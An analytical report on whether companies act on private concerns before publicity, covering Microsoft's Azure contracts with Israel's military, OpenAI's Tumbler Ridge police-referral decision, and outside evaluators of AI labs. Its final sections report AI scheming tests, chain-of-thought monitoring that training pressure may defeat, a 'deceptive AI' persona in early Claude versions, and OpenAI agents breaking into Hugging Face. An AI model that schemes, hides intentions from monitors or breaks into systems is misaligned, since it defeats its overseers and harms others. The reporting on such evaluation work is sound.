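The employees' group calls itself No Azure for Apartheid, after Azure, the platform through which Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI tools. An online appeal, No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft*, lists four demands:

- end all Azure contracts and partnerships with the Israeli military and government
- disclose all ties to the Israeli state, military and technology industry, and commission an independent audit of them
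- publicly call for a permanent ceasefire, as more than 1,000 employees had asked in a petition
- protect employees and their freedom of speech

Part of the campaign took place inside Microsoft. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had soared after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. An employee posted links to the story in an internal forum for raising concerns with senior leaders. More than a dozen others asked whether Microsoft was breaking its own principles on human rights and harmful uses of AI. The AP saw screenshots of the discussion, according to its follow-up story in Fortune (2025), so the private concern is documented. It is not known whether any leader replied.

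| When | What staff did | Who could see it | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Held a vigil for Palestinians | The public | Fired two organisers |
| February 2025 | Questioned the contracts in the leadership forum | Colleagues, until the AP got screenshots | No known reply |
| February 2025 | Protested at a meeting with Satya Nadella, the chief executive | Colleagues, then the press | Ejected five people |
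| April 2025 | Interrupted the company's 50th anniversary event and emailed thousands of colleagues | The public; colleagues for the emails | Parted with both protesters |
| May 2025 | Sent a letter with 1,515 employees' signatures | Management, then the press | Published its review hours later |
| May 2025 | Interrupted talks at the Build developer conference | The public | Fired the first protester |
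| August 2025 | Camped at headquarters and sat in at the office of Brad Smith, the president | The public | Called the police and fired participants |

Microsoft told The Jerusalem Post that one of the two April protesters had resigned, while the organisers said the company had fired both. In April, a spokesperson said Microsoft provided "many avenues for all voices to be heard" (Fortune, 2025). But in *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’*, Nolan (2025) reported in May that the company was blocking internal emails containing words such as "Palestine" and "Gaza". A filter on those words could block an employee's email to a manager about a contract, as well as political emails to thousands of colleagues, which an employer can reasonably stop.

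The public protests strengthened the internal campaign. One organiser told ScheerPost (2025) that the number of people who had signed the workers' petition doubled in the weeks after the April disruption. By late August the petition had more than 2,000 signatures, according to Arab News' *Fired employees accuse Microsoft of complicity in Gaza genocide* (2025).

The concern was hardly ever only private, because staff protested in public for most of this period and the forum discussion began with a press report. The case is therefore a poor test of how Microsoft would have responded to a private complaint.

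### The review that found nothing

On 15 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service. Microsoft had reviewed the matter internally and hired an unnamed outside firm to do more fact-finding, and together they had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company confirmed that it sold the ministry software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation. It had also given the Israeli government limited emergency help to find hostages after the October 2023 attack, approving some requests and refusing others.

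Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers and devices, or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had fired, called the statement contradictory because the company denied that its technology was doing harm while admitting that it couldn't see how customers used it. eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* (2025) reports that he told GeekWire that Microsoft had not engaged with his group during the review. Microsoft also said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. That conclusion needed more support than a finding of "no evidence", which is compatible with being unable to look. A group of shareholders raised similar objections in a filing quoted by Windows Central, complaining that Microsoft had not defined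 "harm", named the firm or explained what kind of assessments it had made.

### What the journalists reported

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation on 6 August 2025. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* says it drew on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian.

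The story concerned Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure it could keep the calls of millions, and its staff talked of storing "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

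Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians through its services, and that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft was storing or processing data for it, but Microsoft's own findings soon contradicted this.

Microsoft's review missed the recordings because the company does not look at what its customers store, a practice its May statement had not mentioned. Microsoft had admitted in May that it could not see into the ministry's own equipment or competitors' servers, but the recordings were reportedly on Microsoft's own cloud.

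### The service cut and what it left in place

On 15 August Microsoft announced a review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from consultants. It said the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". On 25 September, before the review was complete, Brad Smith told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to one unit of the ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but later coverage identified it as Unit 8200.

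Nasr called this a "significant and unprecedented win" but said the vast majority of the contract remained. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an AP report in SecurityWeek. Smith told staff that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. In June 2026 Microsoft listed the same broad services to the ministry as it had 13 months earlier, including cloud services and AI translation.

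The cut may not have interrupted the surveillance. Israeli military officials said Unit 8200 had expected it and backed up the data beforehand, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon Web Services, a competing cloud, and Microsoft has acknowledged public reports of such a plan. If the transfer went ahead, Microsoft ended its own part in surveillance its staff objected to, but the people whose calls the unit had recorded gained little or nothing.

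Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups then wrote privately to Microsoft, asking it to go further and suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. They published the letter on 10 October. Microsoft has announced no wider suspension since.

### The Israeli branch and the new controls

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli sales and marketing branch, would leave after four years. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that a team from headquarters had visited Israel a few weeks earlier to examine the branch's work with the defence ministry. The team questioned Haimovich about a claim that the branch had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the branch's governance department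 had also left.

Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* says Haimovich's departure stemmed directly from that investigation. Microsoft has confirmed only the departure, so the reason is reported, not documented. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the public shouldn't have to infer the connection. EFF noted that it had joined Amnesty, Access Now and others in a 7 May letter asking Microsoft to publish its findings.

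Microsoft published a final summary on 4 June. The letter may have hurried it, but Microsoft had promised the previous August to make the findings public. In Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company said Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It announced five areas of work:

- stronger human rights checks before it signs contracts related to national security
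- a review of how it oversees security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- regular reviews of its acceptable-use policies as political conditions or projects change
- clearer guidance to employees on those policies and on when to report a problem
- a new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wish

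The work on security clearances may matter most for a case like this one, because an employee with a clearance from a foreign government may be forbidden to tell managers abroad what a military customer is doing. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that, according to the Guardian, the investigators had also looked into whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties. The summary mentions neither that question nor the departures from the Israeli branch.

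The reporting channel had opened the previous autumn. It partly addresses what Shane Jones, the engineer who complained about Copilot Designer, wanted when he asked Microsoft's board in 2024 to review how the company handled reports of AI problems, though nothing links the channel to his request. It is too early to say how well the channel works. IPJC (2026), a shareholder proposal, says that employees have filed internal ethics reports about the use of Microsoft's cloud by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Microsoft says it does not believe the agency is using the cloud for mass surveillance.

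A more serious objection is that neither Microsoft nor Covington examined the stored data. They reviewed only Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft says its privacy commitments to customers required this, and a cloud company that read customers' files whenever a newspaper made an allegation would lose many customers. But Microsoft has therefore confirmed only parts of the story. It has not established what the recordings contained or whether the military used them to choose targets, which was the question behind its May review.

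Microsoft met only a small part of the campaign's four demands. It ended some services to one unit. It commissioned an outside investigation but published only a short summary and no full list of its ties to Israel. It is not known to have called for a ceasefire, and it fired many of the people who protested. In August 2026 organisers were still demanding that it cut its ties to the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

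### Where the facts came from

In his September message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian. He said its reporting had drawn partly on sources outside Microsoft with "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments", and that this had helped the review.

Microsoft can see from its billing records that a customer is using a great deal of storage in the Netherlands, but it cannot easily tell from them whether the files are phone calls or payroll. Once journalists had published accounts from intelligence officers who worked with the recordings, Microsoft could check whether the ministry's use of its services matched those accounts. An employee at headquarters who knew only what was in the news could not have supplied this information, however seriously managers took the complaint. Publicity therefore gave Microsoft new information, whereas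 Meta's leaders had already heard about the risk from their own staff.

But Smith's account is incomplete. The evidence he cited in September came from Microsoft's own records, and much of it presumably existed when the company did its earlier review. The AP had already reported in February that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, and that the military was using Azure to compile material from mass surveillance. According to +972 Magazine, leaked documents showed that the unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. One intelligence source said executives at the Israeli branch had heard that the unit was running out of server space for audio files, and that it was "pretty clear" what those were.

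Some people at Microsoft therefore probably knew enough to be suspicious, even if the reviewers in May did not. The Israeli branch's alleged lack of openness would explain the difference, but the review may also have been too shallow. Investigators learned from the August story which unit, country and type of data to look for. The AP's report had been less specific, and the review that followed it cleared the company.

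Smith had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, since Microsoft would look worse if it had known and done nothing. But he also conceded that a newspaper had found what Microsoft's own review had missed, which is embarrassing enough to make the admission credible.

Some of the journalists' sources worked at Microsoft, but nobody has said that any of them first reported the recordings to the company without result. If one had, the case would fit the claim about private concerns much better.

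### Protest, legal risk and shareholders

Many campaigners credit sustained protest with the service cut. The Real News presented the decision as the result of a workers' revolt when it interviewed three of the fired employees. Microsoft's statements provide some support for this. In May, the company named employees' concerns among its reasons for the review, and in September Smith announced the cut in a message to staff, saying he knew many of them cared about the subject. Protest probably made it harder for Microsoft to drop the matter after its first review.

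The timing and content of the decision fit the press report better than the protests. The group had been protesting since at least May 2024 without any known reduction in services. Microsoft commissioned Covington nine days after the August story, before protesters set up their camp at headquarters. The campaign wanted Microsoft to end every contract, but the company disabled the kind of storage and AI services the journalists had described, for one unit. AFSC, a Quaker organisation sympathetic to the campaign, lists pressure from employees and others in *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, but says the press revelations sparked the decision.

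Legal risk may have mattered too. Globes and Ynetnews say Microsoft feared lawsuits and fines in Europe, where its servers held the data. In 2022, an internal legal opinion at Israel's justice ministry, described by +972 Magazine, had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft has not given legal risk as a reason. If it was one, that strengthens the case that the press was the trigger, because the story made public both the location of the servers and the alleged use.

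Shareholders are a less likely cause of the service cut. On 1 July 2025, five weeks before the story, investors holding about $80 million of shares filed a proposal asking Microsoft to report on how well it prevented customers from misusing its technology to violate human rights (Eko and others' *59 Microsoft shareholders push for improved human rights due diligence* (2025)). Their stake was tiny in a company worth trillions of dollars, and they didn't ask Microsoft to end any service. The lead filer, a Catholic congregation, told The National (2025) that it had held "constructive discussions" with Microsoft over the years, so it had also tried private engagement.

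The vote took place on 5 December, ten weeks after the cut. The board opposed the proposal and it failed, but it received 26.34% support, which GeekWire described as far more than most other outside proposals received that year. Shareholders may have had more influence on the controls announced in June 2026 than on the cut, because those controls deal with the same human rights checks as the proposal, although Microsoft attributes them to Covington's suggestions and its own ideas. Investors holding more than $300 million of shares have filed the proposal again for a vote on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

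## OpenAI's decision not to alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Some of its staff wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided against it. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Most of the victims were at a school. The press reported the staff's disagreement less than two weeks later, and within days OpenAI described rules that made it easier to report users to the police.

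Unlike Microsoft, which had said it could not see what its military customer was storing, OpenAI had read the conversations and had to decide what they meant. The case is a weaker example than it looks of a lab ignoring a private warning until it became public. The deaths would have put OpenAI under great pressure even if the warning had stayed private, and the company may have started loosening its rules before the shooting.

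### The rule in June 2025

An automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later told the Canadian government that the reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether the company should refer the account to the police. OpenAI found a policy breach, but no "credible and imminent planning".

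OpenAI's rule was to report a user to police only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. A user could worry reviewers a great deal without meeting that threshold. For example, someone who describes shootings for several days without mentioning a place or date may be dangerous, but the danger is hard to call imminent.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), OpenAI set the bar high because needless police involvement can distress people and their families, and because users have a claim to privacy. People write to chatbots about violence because they are working on a novel, following the news or angry with someone. If companies reported all of them, police would visit many people who had done nothing, and some people in distress would stop confiding in anyone.

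A later case in Brazil shows the risk of reporting a user to the police. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's government, and the authorities there held the man for 54 days. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the son's life, but if the accusation is false, it led the authorities to detain an innocent man.

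### Whether staff urged a report or debated one

According to the Journal's anonymous sources, about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some read the posts as a sign of possible real violence and urged leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided not to.

Other accounts simplify this in different ways. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, writes that the staff debated a report and "ultimately decided not to" make one, as if they had settled it among themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) says that some staff recommended a report and leaders overruled them. British Columbia goes furthest, alleging in a lawsuit that the review team recommended a referral and that management refused. The first two accounts rely on the Journal, so they add no independent evidence, and the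 province's allegation is untested.

Reports differ on how serious the staff thought the threat was. The Next Web quotes them as describing "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is almost the wording of OpenAI's rule. The Journal uses a weaker phrase, an indication of "potential real-world violence". If The Next Web's version is right, staff and leaders disagreed about whether this user met the rule. If the Journal's is right, the staff may have accepted that she didn't meet it, but objected to the rule itself and wanted an exception.

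OpenAI has confirmed that it considered alerting police and decided against it. Some staff reportedly urged the company to alert them, but this is unconfirmed. Nobody has published the internal messages from June, which would probably show whether they did.

### From the shooting to the apology

On 11 February, the day after the shooting, OpenAI representatives met a British Columbian official to discuss a possible Canadian office. They had arranged the meeting weeks earlier. The next day the company asked the province for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which was investigating. The province later complained, in a statement reported by Global News, that OpenAI had not told anyone in government that it might hold evidence. But the police were the right people to tell, and *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the force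 as saying that OpenAI did contact them.

After the Journal's story, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa, where they met on 24 February. Solomon said afterwards that the company had brought no "substantial new safety measures", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would make changes if OpenAI did not do so very quickly.

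Two days later O'Leary sent Solomon a list of measures:

- OpenAI's criteria for telling the police had become more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.
- Mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases.
- OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- It would get better at catching banned users who return. The shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.
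- It would periodically review the thresholds at which its automated system flags violence.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

Solomon said the commitments did not go far enough. In early March he asked Sam Altman to have OpenAI look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

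Altman wrote in a letter to the town dated 23 April that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. He did not mention that some of his staff had wanted to do so. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### What OpenAI changed and who can check it

| Change | When | Probable main cause | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
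| More flexible criteria for telling police | By 26 February 2026, exact date undisclosed | Unclear | Very little; OpenAI has not published the full criteria |
| Direct contacts with Canadian police | Promised 26 February; in place by late April, according to The Next Web | Ministers' request | The police could confirm it |
| Apology | April | Pressure from local and provincial leaders | Public |
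| Alerts to parents with linked accounts when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence | July | Unclear | Parents who receive one |
| Count of police referrals, and a promised safety report every six months | October | Unclear; O'Leary had promised more transparency in February | Whatever figures OpenAI chooses to publish |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the process in more detail. Reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, and possible cases of serious harm go to a deeper investigation using structured criteria. The test for telling the police is still an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI has therefore kept the main words of the old rule but changed what it accepts as evidence that a case meets it, which makes the change hard to see from outside.

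On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals have risen. OpenAI also didn't say how many led to an arrest. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence.

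Officials well placed to check OpenAI's account have had trouble getting documents. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked in February for details of the company's policies and of its chatbot's exchanges with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to hand over the material in September, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. The provincial government also asked for the chat records and says OpenAI refused. A company may have good legal reasons to withhold a user's conversations, but the public must then rely on the company's own judgement of what they showed. An American journalist published some of the conversations in September, and Ottawa responded that they raised "serious questions" about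 OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

The courts may uncover more. By early September, victims, relatives and witnesses had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed the 30 newest on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI has asked the Californian court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September because OpenAI made its decision in the United States (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.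 If a case reaches discovery, OpenAI may have to produce the June messages, as Meta had to produce its staff's emails about companion chatbots.

As of April 2026, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they find. A federal task force was reviewing the question, with preliminary recommendations due by the summer. Until such a law exists, OpenAI can tighten its criteria again at any time.

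### What the press report added

The deaths alone were enough to prompt OpenAI to contact the police. It asked for an RCMP contact more than a week before the Journal's story. It would probably also have reviewed its rules privately, since it would not want to ban another user, tell nobody, and later learn that the user had killed people.

Without the Journal's story, though, ministers might not have known there was anything to ask about. The police had the information and could have released it eventually, or it could have come out in court, perhaps years later. The Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the account eight months before the shooting, and that some staff had wanted to call the police. The ban alone would probably have led ministers to summon OpenAI to Ottawa. The news about the staff made OpenAI's position much worse, because the company could no longer suggest that nobody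 had seen the danger. The province has based its lawsuit on that point.

The government put pressure on OpenAI mostly because of the Journal's story. That pressure had some effect of its own, since O'Leary attributed the direct police contacts to a request from ministers, and her letter came within two days of their complaint that OpenAI had offered nothing substantial. But the story had such force only because people had died. If the Journal had reported in July 2025 that OpenAI employees disagreed about whether to report one user, few people would have read it, and some of those would have sided with the leaders to protect users' privacy.

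The most important change, the looser criteria, is also the hardest to attribute. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting, but she did not say when it loosened them. Global News asked OpenAI when it had made the changes and got no answer. If OpenAI loosened the criteria in the autumn of 2025, neither the shooting nor anything that followed it was the cause, but earlier publicity could have been. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had already described its practice of referring imminent threats to the police, amid press coverage of violence linked to ChatGPT, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. The June debate could also have prompted the change, which would mean that staff who lost the argument over this user later changed the policy without public pressure, but nobody has produced evidence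 for this.

An early date would only partly help OpenAI, because it would mean the company adopted criteria under which it would have reported this user but apparently did not review the accounts it had already banned.

The outcome counts as a partial remedy. OpenAI changed the rule in the direction the staff had wanted, but the timely warning they had asked for was no longer possible after 10 February.

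### Judging the decision in hindsight

Everyone who now judges the June decision knows what the user did next. Sharma (2026), British Columbia's attorney general, has described the user's messages as "explicit, flagged threats", whereas the Journal's sources described them as scenarios involving gun violence. Both may be fair descriptions of the same text, but a scenario is much easier to read as a threat once it has happened. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would report the account today has the same weakness, because no reviewer can now assess that account without knowing about the shooting.

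The reviewers in June had to choose a response for everyone who wrote things like this, and whether they chose well depends mostly on what share of those people would go on to attack someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI bans 10,000 users a year for similar conversations, that five of them would go on to attack someone, and that police who receive a report prevent one attack in five. Reporting everyone would then prevent one attack a year and send police to 9,995 people who would not have hurt anyone. If 500 of the 10,000 would go on to attack, the same policy would prevent 100 attacks a year, or one for every hundred reports. Nearly everyone would support reporting all of them in the second case, though reasonable people would disagree about the first.

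Whether police could have prevented the attack is also uncertain. Local officers had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Because they knew this history, they might have seen much more significance in a report from OpenAI than the company's reviewers, who presumably did not know it, saw in the account's activity. Or they might have concluded that they had already done what they could. The province reasonably says only that a call "could have prevented the tragedy".

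The staff's warning looks prescient because it came true, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often employees urged the company to report other users who then did nothing violent. If that happened twice a year, leaders should have taken this warning very seriously, but they had much less reason to if it happened every day.

Even without hindsight, though, one could have objected to part of the decision in June 2025. A ban protects OpenAI's service, but it does little to protect anyone from a person who may be dangerous, and it makes that person harder for the company to watch.

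OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts it flagged or banned under the old rule, or how many of those users later harmed someone. It could find out the first number fairly easily. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists exactly 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. The review Solomon demanded in March would have shown how many people who went unreported under the old rule would be reported under the new one, but no result appears to be public. OpenAI's first safety report, due in early 2027, will cover only July to December 2026, when the new criteria were already in force.

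## Changes made after private engagement, without a public campaign

Labs have sometimes made changes in response to private requests. Meta did so in late 2024, when its safety staff persuaded Mark Zuckerberg to keep teenagers away from chatbots made by other users. Most of the other well-documented examples involve outside evaluators, organisations that a lab invites to test its models or check its reasoning about their risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both corrected their work after evaluators criticised it privately, but the evaluators mostly wanted technical fixes. One evaluator asked OpenAI twice how it decides that a model is dangerous and did not get a full answer.

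### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. A company can't recall such a model, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Before the release, OpenAI therefore retrained the model itself to see how dangerous somebody could make it in biology, chemistry and hacking, and whether it would reach "High", a level of dangerous ability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

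OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to criticise its method, but only wanted advice it could carry out within 14 business days. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, while METR's tally was eight. One recommendation was to run further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI then fixed faults that had inflated the scores and retested all the models. It also added training material closer to the test, and separated the questions the model refused from those it couldn't answer.

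In the model card, OpenAI explained why it had rejected some of the reviewers' advice. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied, fairly persuasively, that the test gave a safety signal it couldn't get elsewhere and that removing it would leave a major gap.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about its thresholds. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper on the experiments, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders had to trust that it would not change them. In the model card, OpenAI listed the criteria among the things it had clarified,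 but METR considered its request only partly addressed.

METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. Its discussion of the thresholds originally mentioned differences between the draft and published papers, but METR removed that reference at OpenAI's request. METR disclosed the removal and said its conclusions had not changed, but readers don't know what the differences were.

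The outcome is a partial remedy, which both sides have documented. The case was a fairly easy test for OpenAI because it had invited the criticism and set aside time to act on it.

### Anthropic's corrected risk report

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work in ways that could later lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic thought the risk was very low, partly because people and monitoring software can look for signs of bad intentions in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out while behaving just as badly.

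METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model in a way that put pressure on its reasoning. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

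Over the whole review, the number of problems on METR's list fell from 23 to 12, and some of the 12 were new. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice hidden misbehaviour, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

This is very good evidence against the strong claim that labs act on concerns only once they are public. METR asked a question in private, and Anthropic corrected what it believed about its own model. Anthropic might have found the error anyway, since an internal team was reviewing the same report. But METR attributes the new investigation to its own request, and Anthropic, which could have objected when it reviewed METR's text before publication, changed nothing. The remedy was partial, because METR still had disagreements, including three it considered significant.

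Much of what METR learned still depended on Anthropic's own statements. METR wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the research behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy relating to sabotage.

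The two organisations have continued to work this way. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated review.

### Faults that government testers found

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute, said the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

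The companies reported the results on 12 September 2025 in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Anthropic wrote that the work began as consultations and grew into ongoing tests of its systems at various stages of development. According to NIST, both companies described "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's research and testing. The UK AISI also said the work found weaknesses in the companies' systems and helped fix them.

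It made sense to raise these faults privately, because announcing a security weakness before the company has fixed it helps attackers exploit it. Companies also rarely need persuading to fix such a weakness, since an attack would harm them as well as their users. In most of the publicised disputes, however, the company would have lost money, control or a customer by agreeing to the private complaints.

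The companies and both governments agree that the testing led to fixes for the faults they described, and the evidence is documented. But everyone involved had a reason to present the programme as a success, since the companies wanted to look cooperative and the institutes wanted to look useful.

### Two models held back

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and recommended that Anthropic not release it. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's system card that May, when it released a later version.

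This looks like a complete remedy, but Apollo's advice may have changed little. Developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, most of which they never mean to release, and Anthropic might have replaced this one anyway. The advice could still have influenced how much work Anthropic did on the model's behaviour before launch. METR's later review gives some indirect reassurance about the released version. Anthropic let METR ask Apollo what it had observed. METR also asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions, and received evidence on how the company had dealt with it.

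In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. It had planned to release the model in October. A company gives up far more by postponing a flagship model than by rerunning a test. But nobody has shown that staff had to argue for the decision, so OpenAI may simply have been following its own procedure. Public attention may also have influenced it. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer, and another release that went wrong would have been very damaging.

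### From testing before release to evaluators inside the lab

Traditionally, outside evaluators get a model for a limited time before its release. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has given testers early versions of models, sometimes without the usual safeguards or with the raw chain of thought visible. It offers to pay all testers, though some decline. This kind of testing continues, and METR's *Updates* lists tests before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September.

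Testing a nearly finished model leaves little time to fix what the testers find, and it misses problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

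Public pressure did much to create the new channels for private criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in the autumn of 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field. Anthropic had committed to stronger outside assessment the same month, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

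Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

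OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four narrower projects on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that six Apollo staff would spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor training. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said that the lab's access was not comparable to an employee's.

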